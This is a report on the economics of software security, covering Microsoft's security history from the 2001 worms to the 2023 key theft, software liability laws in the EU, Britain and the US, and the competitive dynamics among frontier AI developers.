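In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software, and infected about 359,000 machines in 14 hours. Nimda followed in September, spreading by email as well as through web servers. CERT/CC (2001), Carnegie Mellon University's centre for coordinating responses to attacks, warned that Nimda could affect Windows 95, 98, ME, NT and 2000. In January 2003 Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software and put many of Bank of America's cash machines out of action. That August, according to eWeek, Blaster infected as many as 10 million computers.

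Microsoft had released a patch before each attack. The *Oral Statement of Scott Culp*, which the Microsoft manager gave to Congress, lists the intervals between patch and attack for Nimda and Blaster. The *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia*, the director of CERT/CC, describes the speed of the worms.

| Worm | Time since the patch | Time to serious damage |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red | About a month | Days |
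| Nimda | Hundreds of days | Within an hour |
| Slammer | Six months | Minutes |
| Blaster | 26 days | Slower than Slammer, much faster than Code Red |

Customers could no longer wait for news of an attack before installing a patch. Federal auditors at the GAO found in *Information Security* (2003) that organisations often applied patches late or wrongly. Microsoft could blame its customers for that, though they could object that it issued too many patches.

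The day after Nimda appeared, John Pescatore of Gartner, which advises companies on buying technology, told those hit by both Code Red and Nimda to look for alternatives to IIS immediately. He accepted that rival programs had holes too, but patches for IIS arrived almost weekly, as Redmond Channel Partner reported in *Gartner* (2001), and installing them raised the real cost of owning it. Companies could follow this advice because most web pages work on any server, and Apache, a free rival, already ran more than half of the world's websites. Replacing Windows on every desk would have been much harder.

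Microsoft answered that IIS was as secure as its competitors' products. IT World Canada reported that many users and analysts agreed, and that some blamed the infected companies' security procedures.

Governments complained too. In March 2002 John Gilligan, chief information officer of the US Air Force, told *USA Today* that the Air Force would take its business to vendors with better security. Munich's city council voted in 2003 to move 14,000 computers from Windows to Linux, but its main reasons were cost and independence from a single supplier. Few large customers left over security, but Microsoft took the danger seriously. Microsoft (2012) described security problems in those years as "threatening trust in software products".

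### The Gates memo

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates emailed all of Microsoft's full-time employees. He wrote that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the email with a mocking introduction, which pointed out that Gates's example of good work, a change to the Outlook email program, had followed years of public humiliation.

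Gates gave commercial reasons. Microsoft was betting on .NET, a plan for programs that would work together over the internet. In Microsoft's copy of the memo, he warned that people would be unwilling or unable to use .NET if they couldn't trust it. He also wrote that some corporations were slow to do business online because "today's platforms don't make the grade". Microsoft had already won the market for PC operating systems, so the memo was mainly about the market the company hoped to win next.

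Outsiders couldn't tell how serious Gates was. Schneier wrote that the memo might be a real change or another marketing tactic. In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002), an analyst who followed Microsoft, counted it as the third security initiative in a year, but thought it had a better chance of succeeding than the others because it came from the top.

Microsoft's engineers already knew much about how to write secure software. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) described a central team that was teaching secure programming to product groups 18 months before Code Red. Howard also wrote a book on the subject with David LeBlanc, and he recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that he gave it to Gates shortly before the memo.

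In early 2002 Microsoft stopped most work on Windows to train its engineers and search the code for security holes. Gates told customers a year later that 8,500 Windows engineers had stopped development for ten weeks. Later accounts put the number at 7,000 programmers (;login:'s *Musings*, 2020) and nearly 10,000 (TechSpective's *The Business World Owes a Lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing*, 2014).

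Microsoft put the cost at about $100 million, roughly a third of 1 per cent of that year's revenue of $28 billion. The delay probably cost more. Directions on Microsoft (2002) had predicted that the initiative might delay the next round of products, and Windows Server 2003 did not go on sale until April 2003. A large security update to Windows XP in 2004 then drew engineers away from the next desktop version, Vista, which went on sale in shops in January 2007, more than five years after XP. Vista had other troubles, so security explains only part of that gap. Microsoft could stop work for ten weeks because its customers could not switch quickly, but a start-up competing with two rivals for its first million users could hardly have done the same.

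### The Security Development Lifecycle

The halt was a one-time effort on products that were nearly finished. In 2004, Microsoft turned it into a permanent routine, the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes what a product team had to do at each stage.

1. Requirements. The central security team assigns the product an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy", who tells the team what it must complete before release.
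2. Design. The team lists the parts of the program that an outsider could reach, called its attack surface, and turns off features that most users don't need. It then does threat modelling, which means working out what the program must protect, how an attacker could get at it, and what will stop them.
3. Programming. Engineers follow coding rules, run tools that scan the code for common mistakes, and review one another's work. They also use fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed data to see if it breaks.
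4. Verification. While outside users try a test version, the whole team searches the code again, including old code carried over from earlier products.
5. Release. Between two and six months before the product is finished, the central team carries out a Final Security Review. If it finds a pattern of holes, the product team has to deal with the cause as well as the holes.
6. Support. After release, engineers repair holes that others report, work out how each one got through, and change the tools or the training.

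Lipner and Howard thought threat modelling was the most valuable part, because it prevents bugs, so no one has to find them later. They thought much less of hiring people to attack the finished product. If such a test found many holes, the earlier steps had failed.

The Final Security Review was the important change to incentives, because the reviewers belonged to a separate group and had no product to ship, whereas a product manager gains from shipping on time. Microsoft made the process compulsory for software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was likely to be used in an organisation, but exempted products such as games for young children. According to Microsoft's own history, product teams often criticised the process as it spread. Lipner and Howard wrote that the benefits, such as fewer patches and more satisfied customers, outweighed the costs, but they gave no figures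 for either.

### What the vulnerability counts show

Microsoft's best evidence came from comparing Windows Server 2003 with Windows 2000, which predated the new rules. Microsoft reported that it issued 9 security bulletins rated "critical" or "important" in Windows Server 2003's first 320 days on sale, down from 40 in the same period for Windows 2000. IIS improved even more. The version in Windows Server 2003 needed only one bulletin in its first two years, for a component that Microsoft no longer installed by default.

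But one bulletin can cover several holes. One in April 2004 repaired 14, including the hole that the Sasser worm used a few weeks later. A vendor can therefore appear more secure by putting more repairs into each bulletin, without changing its code. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reports a later comparison that gave 62 for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61 per cent instead of 78 per cent. The size of the improvement depends on what Microsoft counted and for how long.

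People were also searching Windows for vulnerabilities much harder in 2003 than in 2000, which makes the fall in security bulletins more impressive. But Microsoft was counting its own bulletins, and Lipner and Howard said it was premature to make conclusive claims from such small samples.

Ten weeks of searching had missed the hole that Blaster used, and it was still present in Windows Server 2003. A check that Microsoft's compiler had added to the new system stopped the worm from taking it over. The check worked even though no one had found the hole, which fits Anderson's 2001 advice to remove whole classes of bugs at once.

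Most customers waited years for these gains. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that the new versions would take several years to make up even half of the servers running Windows. Users kept installing patches, which Microsoft began to release monthly in October 2003. The editorial in ;login: concludes that the effort "didn't work", though it concedes that some things got better and the worms slowed down. That verdict seems too harsh, because the worms had been the main threat to Microsoft's sales and they did become rarer.

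Some of the security Microsoft planned in those years would also have helped it keep customers. Microsoft, Intel and others proposed a chip that would store secret keys and check a computer as it started. Anderson thought the design was better suited to locking users into Windows and Office than to preventing infections. Microsoft could not make the full scheme work and shipped Vista without it.

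### A security hole and a Pentagon contract

By 2014 Microsoft was trying to catch up with Amazon, the leader in the new market for cloud computing, where companies rent space on a vendor's servers instead of running their own. Satya Nadella, who became chief executive that February, staked Microsoft's future on its rival service, Azure. In September, Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014) said that Gates had needed a central group to change the company's processes and culture. Microsoft then split that group between its cloud and legal departments.

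In June 2024 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published the account of Andrew Harris, who had worked on security at Microsoft. Around 2017 he concluded that a Microsoft program called AD FS was dangerous. AD FS let employees sign in once to use both their office network and cloud services. An attacker who broke into an AD FS server could copy the key it used to approve sign-ins, forge approvals for any user, and enter the company's cloud accounts almost without trace.

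Harris proposed telling customers to turn off the single sign-on feature until Microsoft had a replacement. By his account, a product manager objected that a warning would alert attackers and upset the federal government while the Pentagon was preparing a cloud contract worth billions of dollars. Government employees signed in with smart cards, which would not have worked for cloud services without the feature. Single sign-on was also one of Microsoft's advantages over Okta, a rival that sold sign-in software.

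The response team that judged vulnerability reports declined to act because, it said, an attacker would first have to break into the customer's own server. Former employees told ProPublica that the team was understaffed and that product managers' pay depended on new features. Nick DiCola, Harris's manager at the time, gave a reason for the hurry similar to Anderson's. If a company loses a new market, he said, "it's much harder to win it back in the future".

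Two security companies, CyberArk in 2017 and Mandiant in 2019, publicly showed how the attack would work. Harris left in August 2020. Four months later, American officials revealed that Russian hackers had entered many networks, often through updates to SolarWinds software. The hackers used forged sign-ins to take data from several agencies, including the one responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft then advised customers to turn the feature off.

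Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft, and he gives only one side of the private conversations. But colleagues remembered him complaining at the time, and Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It replied that protecting customers was always its highest priority and that its assessment had matched the industry's consensus. The second claim has some support, because when CyberArk described the attack to researchers from several companies, they asked what the big deal was.

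Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in 2021 that the attackers exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product. He also said that they had used forged sign-ins in only 15 per cent of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified, and that customers could have protected themselves better. Microsoft later won a share of the Pentagon contract.

Microsoft was losing sales because of poor security in 2002, but in 2017, by Harris's account, it stood to lose more by admitting to a security flaw than by keeping quiet. Its decisions differed because customers had felt the effects of the worms, while almost none of them knew about the flaw in AD FS.

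### The stolen key

In May 2023, hackers whom American officials linked to China got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. The hackers had a Microsoft signing key, which a mail system uses to sign the digital tokens that let users in. Anyone who holds the key can create a token for any user.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explained how an old key had become so powerful. The board was a US government panel of officials and industry experts that investigated serious cyberattacks. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff changed such keys by hand, and after a manual change caused a large cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped changing them altogether. It had no alert for keys that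 were too old. The key should have opened only consumers' mailboxes, but a second mistake let it open those of companies and governments.

Stopping the rotation of signing keys made some sense for a company that wanted to keep its customers happy, because customers notice an outage within minutes but can't see how old a key is.

The State Department discovered the theft using a log of who had opened which mailbox. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers who paid for a more expensive licence. By then Microsoft was taking in more than $20 billion a year from security products, so it made money protecting customers against weaknesses in its own services. The board said charging extra for security logs should stop.

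Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key without proving any of them. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but it told the board that the errors were "not material" and didn't correct the statement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

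The board concluded that the theft was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It quoted the Gates memo and said that Microsoft had "drifted away" from it. The other large cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. The board advised Microsoft's leaders to consider prioritizing security over new cloud features until the company had made substantial improvements, much as Gates had done in 2002.

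Microsoft cooperated fully with the review, and in June 2024 Smith told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. Nadella had already told employees that if security conflicted with another priority, they should "do security".

### The Secure Future Initiative and Recall

Microsoft had announced a new programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, four months after the email theft became public. In May 2024 it tied part of its top executives' pay to progress on security, and it later added security to every employee's performance review. These changes addressed the incentives that ProPublica's sources had complained about. Microsoft said in September 2024 that the equivalent of 34,000 engineers were working on the initiative full time and that it had automated much of the handling of signing keys. Outsiders can check few of the company's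 claims about the initiative.

Seventeen days after Nadella's message, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature for a new line of computers designed to run AI programs. It took a picture of the screen every few seconds so that the owner could search for anything they had seen. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, examined an early copy and found that Recall kept the text from the pictures in an ordinary database, which malicious software on the machine could copy. Another researcher published a program that copied it.

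On 7 June 2024 Microsoft said that Recall would be off unless the owner turned it on. Six days later it withdrew the feature from the computers due on sale that month. In September it described a new design that encrypted the screenshots, asked for a face, fingerprint or PIN before showing them, and let owners remove Recall completely. Testers received it in November and other owners in April 2025, about ten months late.

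Recall suggests that a message from the chief executive doesn't quickly change what product teams build. But Microsoft did fix Recall before it went on sale, which it had not done with AD FS. A thief looking through pictures of your screen is easier to imagine than the forged sign-ins that AD FS allowed. The new computers also had no customers yet, while customers already depended on AD FS.

The record since then is mixed. In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch researcher, found a flaw that could have let him control almost any customer's account in Microsoft's cloud sign-in system. Like the 2023 mistake, it arose because an old component failed to check where a digital pass came from. Microsoft fixed it within days and found no sign that anyone had used it. That month, attackers also broke into hundreds of servers running SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents, after the company's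 first patches failed to close the holes completely.

Customers stayed, and Azure's revenue grew 34 per cent to more than $75 billion in the financial year that ended in June 2025. According to press reports in March 2026, federal reviewers lacked confidence in the security documents for one of Microsoft's government clouds but approved the cloud in late 2024, partly because agencies already relied on it.

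### Tools, laws and leaders

Microsoft made its largest security repairs after it had won its main market, when poor security threatened sales. One company's history can't prove that these conditions caused the repairs, and three other explanations deserve consideration.

Better tools helped, because programs that scan code for mistakes made it practical to search tens of millions of lines. But Microsoft had a secure programming team and some of these tools before the worms, so tools don't explain why it waited until 2002. They don't explain the events of 2023 either, since Microsoft had automated the replacement of cryptographic keys for its business customers but not for consumers. In *Trustworthy Computing*, an article on the lessons of the first five years, Howard called tools critical only "to a point".

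Regulation explains little of the change in 2002, when American law rarely made software vendors pay for security holes. The Federal Trade Commission acted against Microsoft over its security claims for Passport, but only in August, seven months after the memo. Regulation is a more plausible explanation for the change in 2024, when a government panel embarrassed the company and Congress questioned its president. But the panel could not fine anyone, and a new administration dismissed its members in January 2025. An expert interviewed for Help Net Security's *From Windows 9x to 11* argued that Microsoft serves its shareholders, and that a society that wants something different needs laws and fines.

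Leadership mattered, since two security initiatives had preceded the memo and only Gates could stop work on Windows. But Gates also ran the company when it released Windows 95 with almost no security, and Nadella led it both when it put off acting on Harris's warning and when it tied executives' pay to security. Both men changed their orders after the consequences of poor security had changed.

The behavior of the other cloud companies is harder to explain by sales alone. They competed for the same customers, yet the board found that all the major ones had redesigned their systems to guard against the theft of keys. Google had a particular reason to do so, because it had experienced the harm firsthand. In 2009, hackers whom investigators have linked to the 2023 theft broke into Google, stole some of its intellectual property and got into some users' email.

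## Laws that make vendors pay for insecurity

Microsoft lost sales and reputation because of poor security, but courts have rarely made it or any other software vendor pay for what attackers did through holes in its product. The main reasons are the licences customers accept, which limit vendors' liability, and a legal rule that restricts claims for purely financial losses.

### How software escaped liability

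Vendors usually license a program instead of selling it. The typical licence supplies the program "as is" and limits any claim to the price the customer paid. In the 1990s Mortenson, an American building contractor, prepared a bid using a program from Timberline Software. A bug that Timberline already knew about made the bid $1.95 million too low. Mortenson sued, but in 2000 the Washington Supreme Court upheld the clause in the licence that limited the claim to the price of the program.

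A licence can't bind someone who never accepted it, such as Dyn, the company that Mirai knocked offline. But under the economic loss rule, courts in the United States and Britain generally reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's own property.

Suppose a badly made boiler explodes in a bakery and breaks the windows of the café next door. The café's owner can claim for the windows and for the trade lost during repairs. A restaurant further along that isn't damaged, but loses a week's trade because the police close the road, usually can't claim anything. Courts adopted this limit partly because one careless act could otherwise lead to an unlimited number of claims. The flood of traffic that hit Dyn caused no physical damage, so the losses that followed were purely financial, like the restaurant's.

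In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that their contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, which such caps usually don't cover. For ordinary carelessness, Delta could probably recover no more than the capped amount.

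### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Anderson and Moore note that legal theorists have long wanted liability to fall on whoever can best manage a risk. Suppose a vendor could fix a security hole before release for $20,000. If it doesn't, each of its 100,000 customers can expect to lose $5 to attackers unless they spend $10 on protection. No customer will spend $10 to save $5, so if customers bear the losses, they can expect to lose $500,000 in total. A vendor liable for those losses would spend the $20,000 to avoid them.

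Once a patch exists, however, the customer can often prevent the harm most easily. Microsoft had released its patch before WannaCry, and only the owners of the computers could install it. Customers who expected full compensation would have less reason to install patches.

Most supporters of vendor liability therefore want vendors to share it with others. Schneier, in *Information Security and Externalities*, divides responsibility among the vendor, the author of the attack tool, the attacker and the owner of the network, and objects to the owner bearing the entire cost. Richard Clarke, the White House's cybersecurity chief in the early 2000s, wanted vendors and users to share liability, according to eWeek's *Security Quandary*.

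### When liability helps in theory

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies: making the vendor pay for customers' losses from attacks, making it pay the cost of installing patches, and requiring it to meet a government security standard. The results depend largely on how common zero-day attacks are, which begin before the vendor has released a patch.

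Making the vendor pay for losses works less well than one might expect. August explains in *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* that a vendor tends to raise its price and sell to fewer people to limit its exposure.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A program is worth $100 to each of 1,000 businesses and $60 to each of 1,000 households. If only the businesses use it, attacks cost each of them $2 on average. If the households use it too, attackers take more interest and attacks spread further, so each business loses $25 and each household $2.

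| | Sell to everyone | Sell only to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Price without liability | $58 | $98 |
| Vendor's income without liability | $116,000 | $98,000 |
| Price if the vendor repays all losses | $60 | $100 |
| Vendor's income after repaying losses | $93,000 | $98,000 |
| Total benefit to users and vendor | $133,000 | $98,000 |

Without liability, the vendor sells to everyone, but with liability it does better by selling only to businesses. The total benefit then falls by $35,000 because households lose a program worth having. But if the households' infected computers would have done more than $35,000 of damage to outsiders, society is better off without those sales.

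August and Tunca also let the vendor invest in safer code. If zero-day attacks are rare enough, liability for losses can then increase both the vendor's investment and the total benefit, and a government standard can do better than either form of liability. If zero-day attacks are common, liability for losses doesn't help, and the best policy is for the vendor to pay part of its customers' patching costs, as long as those costs aren't too high. The vendor could do this by giving a discount to customers who patch on time.

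It is hard to say which case applies now. VulnCheck's figures for 2025 suggest that zero-day attacks are common among exploited vulnerabilities, but attackers ignore most vulnerabilities, so a zero-day attack on a typical one is still unlikely.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union uses both a security standard and liability. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets the standard. Its opening paragraph gives two reasons for acting: products have widespread vulnerabilities and too few updates, and users know too little to identify and choose secure ones.

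The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Before selling a product, the maker must assess its risks, document how it meets the requirements, and put the CE mark on it, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Products such as smart door locks and baby monitors need a stricter assessment.

The maker may not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which would rule out launching with a serious known bug and patching it later, as the vendor in the earlier example did. Default settings must be secure, and security updates must be free and, where applicable, install automatically unless the user opts out. Products must do as little harm as possible to the services that other devices and networks provide, a rule that addresses the kind of damage Mirai did.

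Makers must repair vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and must tell buyers the month and year support ends. Each update must remain available for at least ten years.

The Act applies in stages, while the new liability rules have a date of their own.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Cyber Resilience Act enters into force |
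| 11 June 2026 | Its rules for the organisations that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Makers' duty to report attacks |
| 9 December 2026 | The Product Liability Directive, for products first marketed from that day |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |

Products already on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the design rules unless their makers substantially modify them, but the reporting duty still covers them. When a maker learns that attackers are using a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), makers file through a web form run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, and a national response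 team then passes the report to other countries.

These reports go to officials, not the public, so they may put less pressure on vendors than publishing a flaw did in Arora and colleagues' study. The 14-day deadline for the final report starts at the fix, so a slow repair postpones the report, though the Act separately requires makers to repair vulnerabilities "without delay".

The maximum fine for breaking the main rules is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Zoom's sales in its 2021 financial year, the maximum would be about $66 million, somewhat less than Zoom paid to settle its users' lawsuit. A small vendor that gained €4 million by releasing a product with a known vulnerability would profit on average unless its chance of receiving the maximum fine was at least 27 per cent. How well the rules deter vendors will therefore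 depend on how often national authorities check.

The Cyber Resilience Act also does not cover a program itself if people use it only through a browser, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now Live*. A separate EU directive on network security applies to larger cloud providers.

### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for damage from defective products without proving that the maker was careless. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly covers software, and therefore AI systems.

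Vendors lose several of their usual defences. A licence can't limit or exclude liability to the injured person. A maker can't avoid liability by showing that the product was safe when sold if it became dangerous for lack of an update the maker could have supplied. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the maker owes, although the victim's own fault can. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. A maker that breaks the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore face a lawsuit as well as a fine.

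The directive does not cover most of the losses this report has described. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data used for work are largely excluded. Someone who lost family photographs in an attack through a defective program could claim, but a company in Dyn's position could not. The directive also does not cover the theft of data that is copied but not damaged, though European privacy law may still give the victim a claim.

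Makers are still not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was in their control. Countries may restrict this defence for some kinds of product.

In May 2026 the EU corrected the directive's start from "after 9 December 2026" to "after 8 December 2026", but many legal guides give the original wording. The 1985 law covers products marketed before 9 December, so under the original wording neither law would have covered a product first sold that day.

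An EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries are late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), written about two months before the deadline, found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished their laws. Twelve others, including Poland, had started, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes Germany as well advanced. In early December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft, although its government said it would meet the deadline.

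Victims in a country that misses the deadline generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself. They have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Britain's rules for connected devices

Britain introduced narrower rules earlier. Since 29 April 2024, makers of internet-connected consumer devices have had to give each unit its own password or let the owner set one. They must also publish a contact for reporting security problems and state how long the device will receive updates.

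The first rule removes the weakness Mirai relied on, at least in new products. The third is weaker than its European counterpart because it requires makers to announce a support period but sets no minimum.

The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules. It can order a company to stop selling or recall a device, and can fine it up to £10 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Importers and shops have duties too, which matters when the maker is abroad and out of the regulator's reach.

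Britain hasn't yet followed Europe on liability. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed treating software as a product under the country's strict liability law. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

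### The United States proposes liability, then retreats

In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed a law to make software vendors liable for insecure products. The law would have stopped vendors with market power from using contracts to avoid all liability, and protected companies that followed recognised methods of secure development. Congress has not passed such a law.

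The government then tried persuasion. In May 2024, 68 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, signed the Secure by Design pledge, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had drawn up. They promised to work for a year towards seven goals, such as reducing default passwords and getting more customers to install patches. The companies reported their own progress, and the pledge had no penalties for missing the goals.

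The US government also tried to use its power as a customer. From 2022, the White House told agencies to buy software only from vendors that declared they had followed secure development practices. In January 2025, four days before he left office, President Biden ordered vendors to supply evidence for those declarations and CISA to check it. President Trump cancelled that requirement in June 2025. In January 2026, his budget office withdrew the 2022 instruction, calling it unproven and burdensome, and let each agency decide what to ask of its suppliers.

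The remaining law mostly prohibits false claims. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission sued D-Link, which had advertised its routers and cameras as secure. The FTC alleged that some of the cameras had the username and password "guest" built into their software. A judge dismissed the claim that the weak security was itself unfair to consumers, because the FTC had not identified anyone who had suffered harm, but allowed some of the claims about misleading advertising to proceed. In 2019 D-Link agreed to run a security programme and accept outside assessments for ten years, but it paid no fine.

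The judge's reasoning favors vendors whose devices harm strangers, or whose customers never learn how a thief got in. It also means that a vendor that does little about security has little to fear if it promises nothing, because the law punishes vendors that boast about security while doing little to provide it.

Vendors that sell to the government run a greater risk. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security holes. The Justice Department said its case didn't depend on whether anyone had broken into the systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission had less success against SolarWinds, which it accused of misleading investors about its security. It lost most of that case in 2024 and dropped the rest in November 2025.

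### Objections

Compliance costs weigh most on small firms. If the paperwork for a device costs €50,000, it adds €5 to each unit for a maker that sells 10,000 and 5 cents for one that sells a million. Large vendors can also spread the cost of patches over more units. Anderson and Moore cite Ghose and Rajan, who found that three American laws hit smaller businesses hardest because the big accounting firms applied one compliance model to everyone. The Cyber Resilience Act has no exemption for small firms, though it spares them fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. The argument against further relief is that a security flaw in a small firm's camera harms buyers just as much.

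Open-source programmers feared that the rules would make volunteers liable for code they give away. Both European laws exclude free software supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a project can accept donations and stay exempt as long as it isn't seeking a profit. Foundations that support such projects have lighter duties and face no fines. A company that builds free code into its product must check it, repair the holes it finds and share any fix with the people who maintain the code. That could help projects like OpenSSL, which had little money before Heartbleed. It may still be hard to tell whether the exemption covers a developer who gives a program away and sells support for it.

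These laws are partly meant to slow releases, but slower releases also keep useful products from buyers for longer, and in Arora and colleagues' model a monopolist may already release too late. Delay is easier to justify when the harm falls on people other than the buyer or when buyers can't see it. Banning known holes might also discourage vendors from looking for them, which may be why the Act separately requires regular testing.

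Rules can produce paperwork instead of security, as the Common Criteria often did. Most makers will assess their own products under the Cyber Resilience Act, and those who pay for an outside assessment may again look for an easy one. Liability is harder to avoid with paperwork, because a certificate doesn't stop someone who has been harmed from bringing a claim. But the Washington Legal Foundation (2004), an American group that favours limits on lawsuits, doubted that litigation reliably leads to better products and argued that developers already faced some liability.

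Courts also need to decide which vulnerabilities a vendor should be liable for. The legal scholar Jim Dempsey sorts them into those a vendor should easily have found, those it couldn't reasonably have found, and those in between, as Vumetric's *On Software Liabilities* (2024) summarises. A hard-coded password clearly belongs in the first group, while many of the holes that AI models are now finding in old code would once have belonged in the second. The same article compares software with food, where restaurants can't remove every risk but are still expected to be liable in some cases.

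Insurance may be the hardest of these problems. Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made vendors pay for all software risks, because one hole can harm millions of customers at once. An insurer can spread the cost of house fires because they rarely happen all at once. The EU directive reduces the exposure by covering only a narrow list of damages, though it sets no overall cap.

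### Evidence that laws work

There is little direct evidence of how these laws affect vendors. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) analysed how long vendors took to release patches and concluded that they react faster under pressure from legislation. Vendors also took less time to patch holes that let attackers read or alter data than holes that only interrupted a service. The study concerns repairs, so it doesn't show that laws lead vendors to make products safer before release.

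The evidence is somewhat better for laws that make failures visible. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared American states before and after the states began requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. They estimated in 2011 that these laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. Gal-Or and colleagues describe a field study by Tang and Whinston in which publicly listing and ranking careless organisations made them less negligent. Organisations that weren't listed improved too.

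The European laws are too new to judge. The European Commission must report on the reporting platform by September 2028, and on the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive by December 2030. The report on the directive must also cover whether companies can get liability insurance.

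## What AI developers gain by being first

For about a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no rival model was clearly better. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on Chatbot Arena, a website where people read two answers from unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Over the next twelve months, models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also each took first place. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported in 2025 that the gap in Arena score between the first and tenth models had shrunk from 11.9 to 5.4 per cent in a year.

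A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, can expect a rival to match its best model within months. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep, are also close behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Leads in software lasted much longer. Lotus, for example, stayed ahead of Excel for four years even though Excel had better reviews.

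New models also appear often. According to NDTV, Nikkei counted 16 models launched by ten Chinese companies in September 2026, and the big American developers launched or updated at least ten to twelve that month. Many of these were variants of existing models, so the count measures how often companies ship, not how often the lead changes. American developers accuse Chinese ones of saving time through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

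### Why customers stay anyway

AI chatbots have weak network effects, because someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter gains nothing when a neighbour uses the same chatbot.

Switching between AI models can also be easy. Many AI developers accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can sometimes change supplier by editing a few lines of code. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, lets users choose models from several companies in one menu. In November 2024 Anthropic published a standard way to connect models to outside data and tools, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within months. A company that has connected its files to one model can therefore connect them to another with less work.

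Yet few business customers switch suppliers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed about 150 technical managers in 2025 and found that only 11 per cent had changed in the past year. Two-thirds had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, but this finding doesn't particularly favour Anthropic.

Customers may stay with an AI supplier partly because rivals' leads are short. Suppose a subscriber would need $20 worth of time to re-create saved instructions with a new supplier, whose model is worth $5 a month more to them. If they expect that model to stay ahead for a year, switching gains them $60, so they switch. If they expect the old supplier to catch up in three months, switching gains only $15, so they stay. When leads are brief, even a little inconvenience can keep a customer from switching, so signing up customers first may be worth more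 than having the best model.

Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from 50 per cent in late 2023 to 25 per cent in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 32 per cent. Total spending more than doubled in the first half of 2025, so a supplier could lose half its share while losing few of its customers, which shows how much new customers matter. Golder and Tellis found a similar advantage of early leaders over pioneers in older markets.

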